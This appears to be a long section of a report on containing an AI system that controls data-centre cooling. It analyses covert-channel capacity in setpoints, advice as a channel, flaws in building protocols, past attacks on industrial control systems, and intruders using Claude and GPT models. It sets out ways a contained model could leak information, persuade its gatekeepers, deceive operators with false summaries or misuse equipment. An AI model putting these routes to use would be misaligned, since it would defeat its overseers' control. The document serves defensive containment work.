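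Capacity, the usual measure of a channel, can understate the danger of short messages. It is the highest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information over the long run. Moskowitz and Kang describe an imaginary channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its capacity is zero because the average rate keeps falling towards zero, yet it can carry a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units of time. They proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion" that accounts for how long the message is and how accurately it arrives.

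Older official thresholds do little to address this problem. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, from the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers in the 1980s, treats a rate above 100 bits a second as high because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts less than one bit a second in most settings and recommends that systems be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The single setpoint with 100 values can carry about 0.02 bits a second, too little to need auditing, but a thousand of them can carry about 22, well above what the guideline would normally accept.

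*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) takes a stricter view than the Defense Department, arguing that many applications should tolerate no leak at all, even through a low-bandwidth covert channel. The department's approach is reasonable for protecting weights, where the leak rate determines whether theft is practical. The stricter view is better supported for short messages, because a channel that stays below every audit threshold could still carry a key in an afternoon.

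Operators who cannot close the channel can still make it much smaller. Limiting a setpoint to five values and one update an hour reduces the information it can carry about 34-fold. The amount of energy this would waste depends on the plant. Operators could measure it by running the plant under these limits with ordinary control software before they connect the model.

Few operators are likely to do the calculation unprompted. NIST's security control SC-31 calls for organisations to look for covert channels and estimate the most information each could carry. But CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a reference page on the control, lists it in none of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for each level of risk. That includes the three baselines for operational technology. A data-centre team could apply the strictest of those three to its cooling plant without estimating how much information a setpoint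 can hold.

### Who or what is at the other end

The model can use setpoints to send a message only if someone outside the boundary can read them or observe their effects, however much information they could encode. In an ordinary building, several people and systems may be able to read them. The BMS stores the values, operators' screens display them, and a controls contractor may keep a copy for maintenance. By Lampson's transitivity rule, each of these belongs inside the boundary unless the operators have good reason to trust it.

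A pump that receives a valid stop command will stop, even if no one outside is cooperating with the model. One bit is enough to send that command, so limiting the channel's capacity does almost nothing to protect the equipment. Protection has to come from limits on what commands can do, including interlocks, which block or force a physical action whenever a fixed condition holds, regardless of the control software's commands. Such limits, like the local check on Google's cooling system, do little for secrecy, because a setpoint with 100 safe values can still carry 6.6 bits each time the model sets it.

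The best recipient for the model's output is a simple controller that runs one device and has no other connections, because the output can then spread only through the device itself. A server that shares data with other systems is worse because it may pass the output to places the operators have not considered, and a person can pass it almost anywhere.

### Hard cases

A model that only reads temperatures stays within containment if the readings arrive through a one-way link. If it instead requests readings over an ordinary network, each request travels outwards, and the model chooses what to ask for and when. "Read-only" access restricts what the model can change but doesn't determine which way information flows. Moskowitz and Kang make the same point about databases, arguing that the program supplying the data should not know when or by whom the data is read, because that knowledge can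 become a covert channel.

Even over a one-way link, several weeks of readings might show the model when staff come and go, when a machine fails or what season it is. Someone able to alter the temperatures could also, in principle, use them to send the model a message, which is a form of the integrity problem. Most operators could reasonably accept these risks, but they should record them as exceptions to the model's isolation.

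The definition is even harder to apply when the model has no link to the building at all, because the power supply and cooling plant still respond to how hard its servers are working. Lampson's program that varied the load on a shared computer is a smaller example of the same effect. Babcock and colleagues warned that an AI could communicate with outside observers by adjusting details of its computation, though they were referring to radio emissions. Carrara and Adams treat channels that cross air gaps as a separate class, and researchers have demonstrated several kinds in the laboratory.

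No running computer is completely isolated, but a link to the chillers still makes a real difference. Without the link, heat from one model mixes with heat from everything else in the hall and changes slowly. Power draw changes faster, but a meter for the whole site still combines thousands of machines. The model may also have little control over its own workload, which depends on the jobs that people and scheduling software give it. Control of the building would let the model send exact values to particular devices, where other systems may record them without noise, and would also let it operate the equipment.

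Operators can also reduce the effect of the workload. Lampson suggested slowing a confined program down or generating spurious activity so that its load matches what the customer specified. In a data hall, this could mean running filler jobs to keep the power draw steady, which would use extra electricity. Perfect isolation was never available, so it makes sense to compare any facility integration with the same model in the same building without the integration.

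A person who carries out the model's advice is also a channel, even without a cable. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on "oracle" AI systems that act only by answering questions, found considerable difficulties in controlling even these. Babcock and colleagues point to role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let it out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result. This is thin evidence about real systems, because humans played both parts, but it shows that instructing a person to refuse is not a dependable barrier.

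Advice can also carry far more information than a setpoint. A 300-word recommendation takes about 14,000 bits to store as plain text, more than the single setpoint with 100 values could carry in a week. Sensible English conveys much less information than that, but even a tenth of it would be most of what the setpoint could carry in a day. So a model that only gives advice may be able to send out more information than one that controls a chiller directly, even though the person can refuse to touch the equipment.

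*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* suggests protocols that keep an AI's messages too simple to manipulate anyone. For cooling advice, operators could replace free text with a form with five temperature setpoints. Each recommendation would then carry about 2.3 bits, and the person receiving it would see a temperature without any argument for it.

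## Security weaknesses in building control networks

In a large building, a model's setpoints would probably go through the building management system (BMS), which connects the building's systems to each other. In data centres as elsewhere, one installation often runs the door access and lifts as well as the cooling, according to Koranne's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025). O'Brien's *OT security* (2025) adds that a BMS may connect to the software that manages a data centre's computers and its IT support requests, and that these tools often need a link to the IT network. A company that connects a model to its chillers through the BMS may therefore also give it an indirect connection to the door locks and the office network.

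*On Building Automation System Security* (Morales-Gonzalez, Harper and colleagues) describes a real system serving two university buildings. One data network runs within and between the buildings. Slower wiring connects it to the room controllers, and in one building some of those controllers connect to a third network that uses a different protocol. A single building management system (BMS), located outside both buildings, configures and monitors the whole system. Firewalls and virtual partitions restrict access to it, but anyone with proper access to the BMS can reach equipment in both buildings.

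### How the devices communicate

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that devices exchange. BACnet, which dates from 1995, is the most widely used in buildings. Estimates of its market share range from 60%, quoted by Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues, to 77%, quoted in *BACnet or “BADnet”?* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues. BACnet devices can read each other's values, such as a temperature, and write new ones, such as a setpoint. The messages travel over ordinary data networks or over slower wiring called MS/TP, which typically serves sensors and small controllers.

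KNX, introduced in 1999, connects sensors, switches and actuators along shared lines of up to 256 devices, and couplers join these lines into larger networks. A presence detector on a KNX line might send a message that makes an actuator open an air damper.

LonWorks dates from 1988 and uses a protocol called LonTalk, in which devices share named values. For example, a cooling controller might publish a room temperature of 22.5 °C, and the BMS a target of 25 °C. According to Claroty's *Examining the Legacy BMS LonTalk Protocol*, BACnet has replaced LonTalk in many buildings, but LonTalk survives inside many manufacturers' own systems. LonTalk's dedicated chips reached the end of their official product life in 2025.

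In their original forms, all three protocols let a device act on a command without proof of who sent it. A message gives the sender's address, but nothing in it shows that the address is genuine. The designers relied on isolation to keep outsiders off the network. Siemens' *Cybersecurity for building operations* says that security "wasn't much of an issue" in BACnet's early days, before building controls and IT systems converged. Zhang and colleagues note that BACnet still requires a secure network and does not aim to protect devices from an attacker who is already on it.

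Letting devices accept commands from anything on the network works tolerably well while everything on the network belongs there. If operators connect a contained AI system, however, the other devices will accept commands from a system the operators do not trust. Suppose the operators want the model to change only one setpoint and write that limit into the model's own software. If the model got around the limit, an unsecured chiller would accept its commands for other settings too. The limit therefore has to sit between the model and the network, where the model cannot change it.

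### What recent studies found

Zhang and colleagues ran laboratory tests on 15 BACnet products and five KNX products from leading manufacturers, and presented the results at a security conference in February 2026. They found 26 previously unknown flaws, 18 in the BACnet products and eight in the KNX products. Manufacturers confirmed 24 of the flaws, and nine received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

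The flaws arise from message values that the standards leave undefined. The standards give each part of a message a fixed amount of space, which is sometimes more than its permitted values need. Manufacturers often failed to check for the surplus values, so receiving one could make a device malfunction. The KNX products had passed certification anyway because the tests cover only defined values. Some flaws could make a device pass on unauthorised commands, and others could stop a router or crash the management software.

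A filter between a model and the building that checks only whether a setpoint is in the permitted range could still pass a malformed message that the receiving device mishandles. It would be safer for the filter to discard the model's message and write a new one containing only the approved setpoint.

O'Brien counted the published flaws in products from four large suppliers, Honeywell, Johnson Controls, Schneider Electric and Siemens. There were 88 in the nine months from December 2024 to August 2025, compared with 78 in the previous 12 months, so the monthly rate rose by about half. Average severity rose from 7.0 to 7.7 on a ten-point scale. These numbers are weak evidence that the products got worse, because researchers may have looked harder. All five of the most common weaknesses involved software that accepted whatever arrived over the network without checking it.

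In April 2026, Claroty published research on the standard that carries LonTalk over internet-style networks. The affected devices include gateways, which translate between protocols and may handle BACnet, Modbus (an older protocol common in industrial and power equipment) and web traffic at once. Claroty's *The Risky Road Bringing Building Management Systems Online* warns that an attacker who takes over one gateway can use it to manipulate the building's other systems. Mitchell (2026), in *Claroty flags IP flaws in building management systems*, reports that one of the two manufacturers whose devices Claroty tested supplies airports, hospitals and data centres. A data hall could therefore be exposed to a weakness in a protocol it does not use, if a gateway elsewhere in the building supports that protocol.

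The broadest count also comes from Claroty (2025), which analysed more than 467,000 building management devices at 529 organisations. It reported that 75% of the organisations had devices with known exploited flaws, meaning flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. The share of devices with such flaws could be far smaller. The organisations had nearly 900 devices each on average. If each had exactly that many and the flaws were scattered at random, one flawed device in about 640 would produce the 75% figure.

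Claroty's summary of the same study also says that 51% of organisations have devices with both an insecure internet connection and flaws linked to ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. This figure is ambiguous, but in the press release it seems to mean 51% of the organisations already in the 75%, or about 38% of the whole sample. Within the affected organisations, 2% of devices had this combination of risks.

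Claroty has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software that finds and protects this kind of equipment, and its recommendations closely match its products. It describes the sample only as organisations that its researchers observed, so the sample may not represent buildings in general. The study is good evidence that old flaws are widespread, but a poor basis for estimating the risk at a particular site. The US Department of Energy, which does not sell such products, also reports that half of commercial buildings typically have devices exposed to the internet.

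### Why the weaknesses persist

Building equipment lasts much longer than office computers. Zhang and colleagues note that sensors and controllers often stay in service for decades, in ceilings, plant rooms and other places that are hard to reach. Some equipment is too old to patch, and updating the firmware (built-in software) on the rest requires planned downtime and carries some risk of failure. Data centre operators therefore have good reason to hesitate before interrupting the cooling for an update. The Department of Energy lists faulty patches among the causes of disruption in smart buildings, alongside user errors and poor maintenance.

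Contractors' remote access is another cause. O'Brien found that many building and industrial systems rely on web consoles and internet connections for support, training and updates. Claroty lists unmanaged third-party remote access among the main risks to building systems. SANS Institute (2025) surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals and found that remote access was one of the two factors driving the highest risk, although the survey covered industry in general, not buildings specifically.

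Office buildings commonly have a remote maintenance link to their building management system. If the building houses a confined model that can write to that system, the link connects the inside of the containment boundary to a computer at another company. The containment team may not know about the link, because the facilities department could have agreed to it in a service contract years before the model was installed.

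Facilities and IT staff also have different priorities, which can leave nobody clearly responsible for the connection between their systems, and each side may assume that the other has secured it. ASHRAE's white paper *BACnet Secure Connect* (2018) described facilities managers who wanted more data, more often, from more devices, and IT departments with little capacity to learn systems that did not follow their standards. According to Siemens, IT departments also objected that BACnet created excess traffic on their networks and needed complicated manual management.

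Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) reports that genuine physical air gaps are rare outside high-security settings such as military sites, although many operators say they keep building controls behind one. Elsewhere, staff often cross the gap for reporting, management and maintenance, using removable drives, software links or web portals for remote access. Operators are also under growing pressure to share live data as their computers become denser and hotter. Data that moves every second needs a connection that stays open, not just the brief one needed for a weekly export.

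Someone who copies energy records from the building management system (BMS) to a USB drive every week may still sincerely tell a containment team that the BMS is air-gapped. The team would learn more by asking for a list of every way data entered or left the BMS over the past year, including USB drives and visiting engineers' laptops.

### What the secure versions fix

BACnet Secure Connect, published in 2019, gives each device a secret key and a matching digital certificate that proves its identity. When a device joins the network, it and a central hub check each other's certificates and set up an encrypted connection. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that an outsider without a valid certificate can no longer read the traffic, send commands or pose as another device. *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026) describes the result as a trust boundary based on device identity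 instead of position on the network.

KNX has two secure versions. KNX Data Secure protects messages on any kind of wiring, while KNX/IP Secure protects messages on data networks. Under KNX Data Secure, each device comes with its own setup key, and once installed it accepts management commands only from the software that set it up. A counter in each message stops attackers from resending a valid command they recorded earlier. LonWorks had no official secure version when Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues wrote their survey.

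These improvements would help contain an AI system. On a BACnet Secure Connect network, a model could prove only its own identity, so it could not pose as an operator's workstation unless it obtained that machine's secret key. Investigators could also trust records of who sent each command more. However, encryption would hide the commands from anyone monitoring the cables, so the containment team would need to record them at the hub. The standard also allows devices to connect to each other without using the hub, an option the team should disable for the model.

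BACnet Secure Connect covers only data networks, and MS/TP wiring has no secure version. Routers can connect the secure and older parts of a system, which lets owners upgrade gradually. Zhang and colleagues showed that malformed messages from the older wiring could crash management software on the secure side, even without a valid certificate. They also say that most real systems lack the full secure setup.

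The BACnet and KNX Data Secure standards both call key storage "a local matter", which leaves manufacturers to decide how well a device protects its keys. Someone who steals a poorly designed device may be able to extract the keys. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues also found that none of the secure protocols they studied addresses secure boot, a check at start-up that a device's software is genuine.

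The most important gap for containment is that secure protocols do not restrain a party with legitimate access. A certificate identifies the sender of a command but does not show whether the command is harmful. If a company gives a model a certificate to set the chilled water temperature, the network will deliver a damaging setpoint as reliably as a sensible one, and will protect it from tampering.

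In November 2024, ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024) announced an addition to the BACnet standard that covers authorisation between devices, which limits what each device may do. Under these rules, a protected operation requires both an authenticated device and a policy that allows that device to perform it (ASHRAE, 2025). Most BACnet operations remain open to devices without this permission, according to *BACnet AuthRequest Service*, documentation from the software vendor Chipkin.

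With suitable equipment, operators could use such a policy to let the model write one setpoint and block changes to other protected settings. This would be a large improvement on the older protocols, although devices without the feature will probably remain in use for many years. The policy would not stop the model from choosing a harmful value for that setpoint or using permitted values to carry a message.

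Encryption would not stop such messages either, because the BMS must decrypt the setpoint before using it. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues found few studies of covert and side channels in building protocols, and even fewer for the secure versions. They list BACnet Secure Connect's resistance to covert channels as unknown.

### Would a purpose-built AI facility have these faults?

Much of this evidence comes from shops, hotels, hospitals and other ordinary buildings with old equipment. A company building a new facility for advanced AI could buy modern controls, choose secure protocols and hire specialists to install them. It might then reasonably expect to avoid most of these faults.

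Large data centres also have these weaknesses. Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, published in July 2026, covers more than 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centres. The table shows how many devices of each type outsiders could reach directly from the internet, and how many were "one hop" away, meaning that they communicated with an exposed system.

| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop away |
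|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 41% |
| Cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 33% |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 20% |
| Building management | 39,335 | 266 | 14% |

A check for direct internet connections alone would have flagged only one of the cooling devices, although a third of them were one hop from an exposed system. Of the 66,395 building management devices also counted in the study, 88% used insecure protocols and 40% had outdated firmware. Only about 1% had known exploited flaws, which suggests that these sites were better maintained than the 2025 figures for organisations might imply.

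TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* offers weaker evidence from a separate scan. It reports 6,300 building and industrial control devices on the public internet within a kilometre of more than 1,000 American data centres. A device close to a data centre may belong to a neighbouring office or shop, and TrendAI is also a security vendor.

Claroty studied commercial sites whose owners were not trying to contain anything. A determined owner could avoid MS/TP wiring, refuse remote maintenance and keep the firmware up to date, which would remove many of the faults reported in these surveys. Military sites show that genuine air gaps are possible for owners who accept the inconvenience.

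Such an owner would still have to buy equipment from the same manufacturers as everyone else. Zhang and colleagues found their flaws in products from market leaders, and O'Brien warns that even modern systems are vulnerable. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption, create safety hazards* describes flaws that researchers found in data-centre equipment from Trane and Vertiv, which the manufacturers helped to fix before the findings became public. The fixes protect only the sites that install them. At an isolated site, someone has to carry each update across the air gap, so the owner must either run equipment with known flaws or regularly bring in outside software.

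New AI facilities may also need more connections than older buildings. Uptime Institute describes a pilot in March 2026 by Phaidra, CoreWeave, Nvidia and Applied Digital, in which AI agents adjusted the liquid cooling setpoints for a cluster of AI servers. The agents reduced processor temperature spikes by 75% to 80%. They responded in under ten seconds, compared with three to five minutes for the cooling unit's own controls.

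According to Uptime Institute, the cooling system probably needs a continuous two-way link between the server cabinets' power equipment and the cooling controller to respond quickly enough. It also sends data one way to the cloud, and there are plans to connect it to the power management system and the building management system (BMS). These links are not mistakes by the builder, because the cooling system needs fast data from the servers to work as intended. A contained model given the same job in a new facility will therefore have legitimate access to the cooling equipment from the first day, however well the builders secure everything else.

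## What attacks on industrial control systems have shown

A contained model that runs its own cooling would start with the kind of access that attackers on industrial equipment have had to work to get. Past attacks on industrial control systems, such as those at power stations and water plants, are therefore the best evidence of what such access makes possible, and a few attacks on buildings add to it. People and removable media have carried attacks across an air gap, and attackers have used valid commands to do damage, shown operators false readings, and reached safety systems. But the physical damage was usually modest, and none of these incidents involved a contained AI system.

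### Getting across an air gap

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems reportedly had no internet connection, so the software probably arrived on a removable drive or an engineer's laptop, perhaps without the carrier's knowledge. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium, and some broke. Outside analysts estimated from inspection records that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran's president acknowledged problems in a limited number of them. Most analysts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, which have never officially confirmed their involvement.

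Stuxnet is evidence that malware can get into an isolated facility, but the operators of a contained model worry at least as much about what gets out. Still, a drive can carry files both ways, and an engineer who brings in an update for the chillers may leave with the chillers' logs.

Many of the attacked sites were connected to outside networks, even if their staff believed otherwise. In July 2026, intruders interfered with controllers at American water utilities. CISA (2026) warned that even utilities with mature security should check their external connections, because operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed undocumented mobile-network modems. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the intruders most often got in through controllers connected directly to such modems.

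A private network did not protect a Polish heating plant either. CERT Polska, the country's national incident response team, describes an attack on a combined heat and power plant that supplies 50,000 residents in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers came in through a private mobile network, a closed service that phone companies sell for connecting remote equipment. A configuration error let any device on the network communicate with any other. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route, and its surveys suggest the same configuration is common in Poland.

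Nine days before that report came out, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) had recommended private mobile networks as one way to isolate water equipment. The advice is still reasonable if someone checks that the network keeps its devices apart. A containment team would also have to inspect the cooling equipment, because a chiller with a modem built in by its manufacturer connects the plant to the outside without any cable that would appear on a network plan.

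### Valid commands that did damage

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, several people operated the circuit breakers from outside, using remote-access tools or control software. The companies believed the attackers had obtained genuine login details beforehand. Opening a breaker is an ordinary operation, and the equipment carried out the attackers' commands as it would have carried out an employee's.

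All three companies also reported the same malware on their networks, but the investigators did not know whether it had played any part. Their account relies mainly on interviews with the companies' staff, because they could not review the technical evidence independently.

The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased some computers, disabled communication equipment at substations and reportedly scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* adds that they flooded the companies' phone lines so customers could not report the outage, which lasted up to six hours in some areas.

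A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. Software issued the switching commands, which people had issued by hand a year earlier. The FBI describes both blackouts as the result of attacks attributed to Russia.

The case most like an attack on cooling occurred in January 2024 in Lviv, in western Ukraine, when more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for about two days in sub-zero temperatures. SANS Institute reports that the attackers sent unauthorised commands to a municipal energy company's heating controllers, causing malfunctions and inaccurate measurements. Unit 42's *FrostyGoop’s Zoom-In* credits the official disclosure to a cyber centre affiliated with Ukraine's security service. The attack took little sophistication, as the headline of CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack* suggests.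 FrostyGoop worked through a widely used industrial protocol.

Attackers have turned ordinary functions against the owners of buildings too. In 2021, a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of devices it had installed in an office building, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controls. The devices used the KNX protocol, which lets an installer protect them with a key. The attackers had wiped about three quarters of the devices and locked the owner out by setting their own key. Staff had to turn the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. In 2026, the intruders at American water utilities similarly changed passwords on the controllers.

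Heavy network traffic can also shut off a building's heating, even if it contains no harmful command. In autumn 2016, a flood of traffic repeatedly restarted the computers that controlled heating and hot water in two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland. The facilities company restored the heating by limiting the traffic. An AI system that sent far too many requests, even by mistake, might similarly overload an old controller, so operators have a safety reason, as well as a secrecy one, to limit how often a model can send anything.

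The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 appear to have used genuine accounts, so checking each sender's identity and permissions would probably have done little to stop them. They caused harm by opening many breakers at several sites within a short period, when nobody at the companies had a reason to. For a model that controls cooling, the protection against similar harm would be a limit, enforced outside the model, on how many devices it can change at once and how far it can move a setpoint in an hour.

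### False readings

While Stuxnet interfered with the centrifuges, it showed the plant's operators recordings of normal readings. These recordings were probably as important to the attack as the commands sent to the centrifuges, because operators who saw the true readings could have stopped the machines.

Newer attackers have also tampered with what operators see. CISA (2026) and its partners warned that actors affiliated with Iran had manipulated data on control screens in several American sectors, including water and energy, and that the victims had suffered disruption and financial loss. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises later research on one Iran-linked group by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2023 the group was putting slogans on operators' screens, so victims could see that something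 was wrong. It has since moved on to rewriting control programs and faking the displayed values.

Intruders in the American water attacks mostly cut utilities off from their own controllers, by changing network addresses and passwords, rather than showing operators false readings. Staff who lose a display know they have lost it and can send someone to look at the pump, but they have no reason to do so if the display shows plausible false numbers.

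An AI system could give operators false information without anyone tampering with a sensor or a screen. If staff learn about the cooling mainly from the model's summaries, an inaccurate summary has the same effect as a faked display, whether the model is deceptive or just wrong. Staff need some gauges that the model cannot write to, and they need to read them often enough to notice when they differ from the summaries. An outsider could also cause a well-behaved model to overheat the hall by falsifying its temperature readings.

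### Attacks on safety systems

In 2017, attackers got into the safety system meant to shut down a Saudi Arabian refinery in an emergency. The FBI says their malware, Triton, was designed to make such systems stop working or work unsafely. A US indictment, reported in Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, charged a Russian national over the attack, which twice triggered emergency shutdowns.

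According to E&E News, two emergency systems took part of the refinery offline on the evening of 4 August 2017, while engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Staff could not tell from the usual signs that someone had compromised their last line of defence. This is not good evidence that the readings were false, since the plant may really have been running normally.

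Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* draws a more favourable conclusion. It notes that the safety system detected an anomaly and shut the refinery down, as designed, and that investigators found several security lapses that had made the breach possible. But if the malware had worked as its makers presumably intended, the plant would have kept running without protection, and nobody would have known until an emergency.

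Triton proves that attackers can reach a safety system over a network, but not that they can reliably disable one. The sensible response for an AI site is to use interlocks with no network connection to anything the model can reach. After the Ukrainian blackout, CISA advised operators to plan for safe operation or shutdown on the assumption that the control system is actively working against them. CISA had intruders in mind, but the assumption also suits a plant controlled by a model that its owners do not yet trust.

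### How much damage the attacks did

There were many attacks in 2025 and 2026, but the most ambitious largely failed. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged control devices and cut communication with the grid operator, but electricity production continued. At the heat and power plant, they had spent a long time inside the network, stolen operational information and gained privileged accounts, but security software blocked the program meant to erase the plant's data.

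Britain had a smaller case in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) cites a newspaper report that a small generator was offline for four days. The government confirmed an incident and said the wider energy system was never at risk.

| Date | Target | Physical effect | Official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in 2010 | Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, by outside estimates | Partial acknowledgement by Iran |
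| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers without power for hours | CISA |
| Autumn 2016 | Two apartment buildings, Lappeenranta | Heating and hot water interrupted | None; the facilities company described it |
| December 2016 | Electricity grid, Kyiv | Part of the city without power for about an hour | FBI |
| 2017 | Refinery, Saudi Arabia | Two emergency shutdowns | US indictment |
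| 2021 | Office building, Germany | Hundreds of devices out of reach, most of them wiped | None; security researchers described it |
| January 2024 | Heating company, Lviv | Over 600 buildings without heat for two days | Ukrainian security service's cyber centre |
| December 2025 | Large heating plant and over 30 wind and solar farms, Poland | No loss of heat or electricity | CERT Polska |
| December 2025 | Smaller heating plant, Poland | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly; heating continued | CERT Polska |
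| July 2026 | Water utilities in at least seven US states | Some loss of pressure, flooding and boil-water notices | FBI and EPA; CISA |
| July 2026 | Small generator, Britain | Reportedly offline for four days | UK energy department |

Only Stuxnet clearly destroyed a large amount of machinery. Several attackers ruined control devices, which took time and money to replace, but the turbines, pipes and breakers mostly survived. There may be exceptions, because a notice from the Virginia Department of Health says that attacks by pro-Russian activist groups on water, food and energy sites have caused physical damage, though it doesn't specify what was damaged.

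E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack*, from the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rated the 2015 Ukrainian blackout low in its effect on the power system, because it reached a very small share of consumers and lasted only hours. The analysis adds that the power companies themselves would probably rate it high or critical. An AI developer should take the companies' view, because losing one data hall could be serious for anyone relying on it to contain an AI system, even if the loss barely affected the grid.

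Many victims recovered quickly. In Braham, Minnesota, workers noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. No residents lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. Minnesota had more than 30 affected systems, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials found no evidence in any of the affected states that anyone had made drinking water unsafe.

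The FBI and EPA observed that the harm at each utility depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. This may be harder to do in time at an AI server hall than at a small town's water utility, because the hall has no reserve comparable to a water tower holding two days' supply, and staff may have only minutes to act. Operators could still protect the equipment by switching the servers off, whereas a water utility cannot stop supplying its customers.

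The best-prepared attacks took a long time to prepare. The Iran-linked group spent 18 months building its tools, and the investigators of the 2015 blackout thought extensive reconnaissance had probably preceded the attack. When the Lviv malware became public in 2024, Unit 42 counted it as only the ninth known piece of malware made for operational technology. Some attempts failed, including one in spring 2025 on a thermal power plant in western Sweden, which a Swedish minister disclosed a year later, according to the SANS Institute.

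However, the water attacks and the Lviv case suggest that an attacker who has a connection can fairly easily switch something off or lock its owner out. The long preparation seems to be for getting that connection, or for damaging particular machines without anyone noticing.

One famous case may not have been an attack. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had raised the setpoint for lye, a caustic chemical, at the town's water plant to about 100 times its normal level before an operator reversed the change. Two years later, the former city manager said an employee had probably done it by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar should therefore not count as evidence about hackers. If the former manager is right, it is limited evidence about the risk from authorised users, because an employee's mistake would have been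 enough to set a dangerous dose.

### How far this applies to a contained AI system

These attackers mostly wanted to disrupt or destroy equipment. Some also stole information, but none of the cases shows anyone using a plant's pumps, heating or breakers to get information out of an isolated site. The incidents are good evidence that a model in control of a cooling plant could stop or misuse it, but almost no evidence about whether the model could use the plant to pass a message or a copy of itself to the outside.

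The comparison understates the risk of disruption in one way. The intruders began outside and spent much of their effort finding a route in, obtaining logins and learning how the site worked. A model that runs the cooling would have most of that access and knowledge on its first day, so the 18 months that an outside group needed is a poor guide to how long a model would need.

Lack of expertise is also becoming less of a barrier. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The intruder had shown no particular interest in industrial equipment or knowledge of it. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server as a gateway to the control systems and an important target, and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and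 Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the controls. It concluded that the models had sped up the intruder's work but added no new methods of attacking industrial equipment, and reported that it had not yet seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

Tests show how quickly this could change. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a simulated attack on industrial controls called Cooling Tower. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, although the institute cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks. By May, a Mythos model had succeeded in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Developers have built stronger models since. People set the AI to work in both the Mexican case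 and the test, so the results are evidence only of whether a contained model would know how to attack its own building, not of how likely it is to do so.

In other respects a contained model is in a weaker position than an intruder. The Iran-linked group worked from rented servers abroad and used genuine engineering software, which made its traffic resemble an engineer's normal session. The operators of a contained model know where it runs and which link it uses, so they can record every command, test the link's limits beforehand and disconnect it at the first odd request. The model also cannot choose its target. The attackers of July 2026 went after more than 100 exposed water systems and needed only some of them to be weak. A model has only one building, and the owner has presumably protected it more carefully than a small water utility could afford to.

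The value of this supervision depends on whether anyone is paying attention. In Poland, the attackers moved around a large heating plant's network for a long time before the security software stopped them. A model that had adjusted the chillers sensibly every five minutes for a year would attract less suspicion than those attackers should have. Its operators would need to keep the command records where the model cannot change them, and assign someone to read them without relying on the model's account of what it did.

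## Physical signals that can cross an air gap

None of the recorded attacks on industrial plants used the equipment to get information out of an isolated site. But laboratory researchers have studied for about two decades whether a computer with no network link can send data to a nearby device, and they have found that it can, in small amounts. A working computer gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and draws a varying electric current. Software can vary these by changing how hard the computer works, and a second device can detect the changes and turn them back into data.

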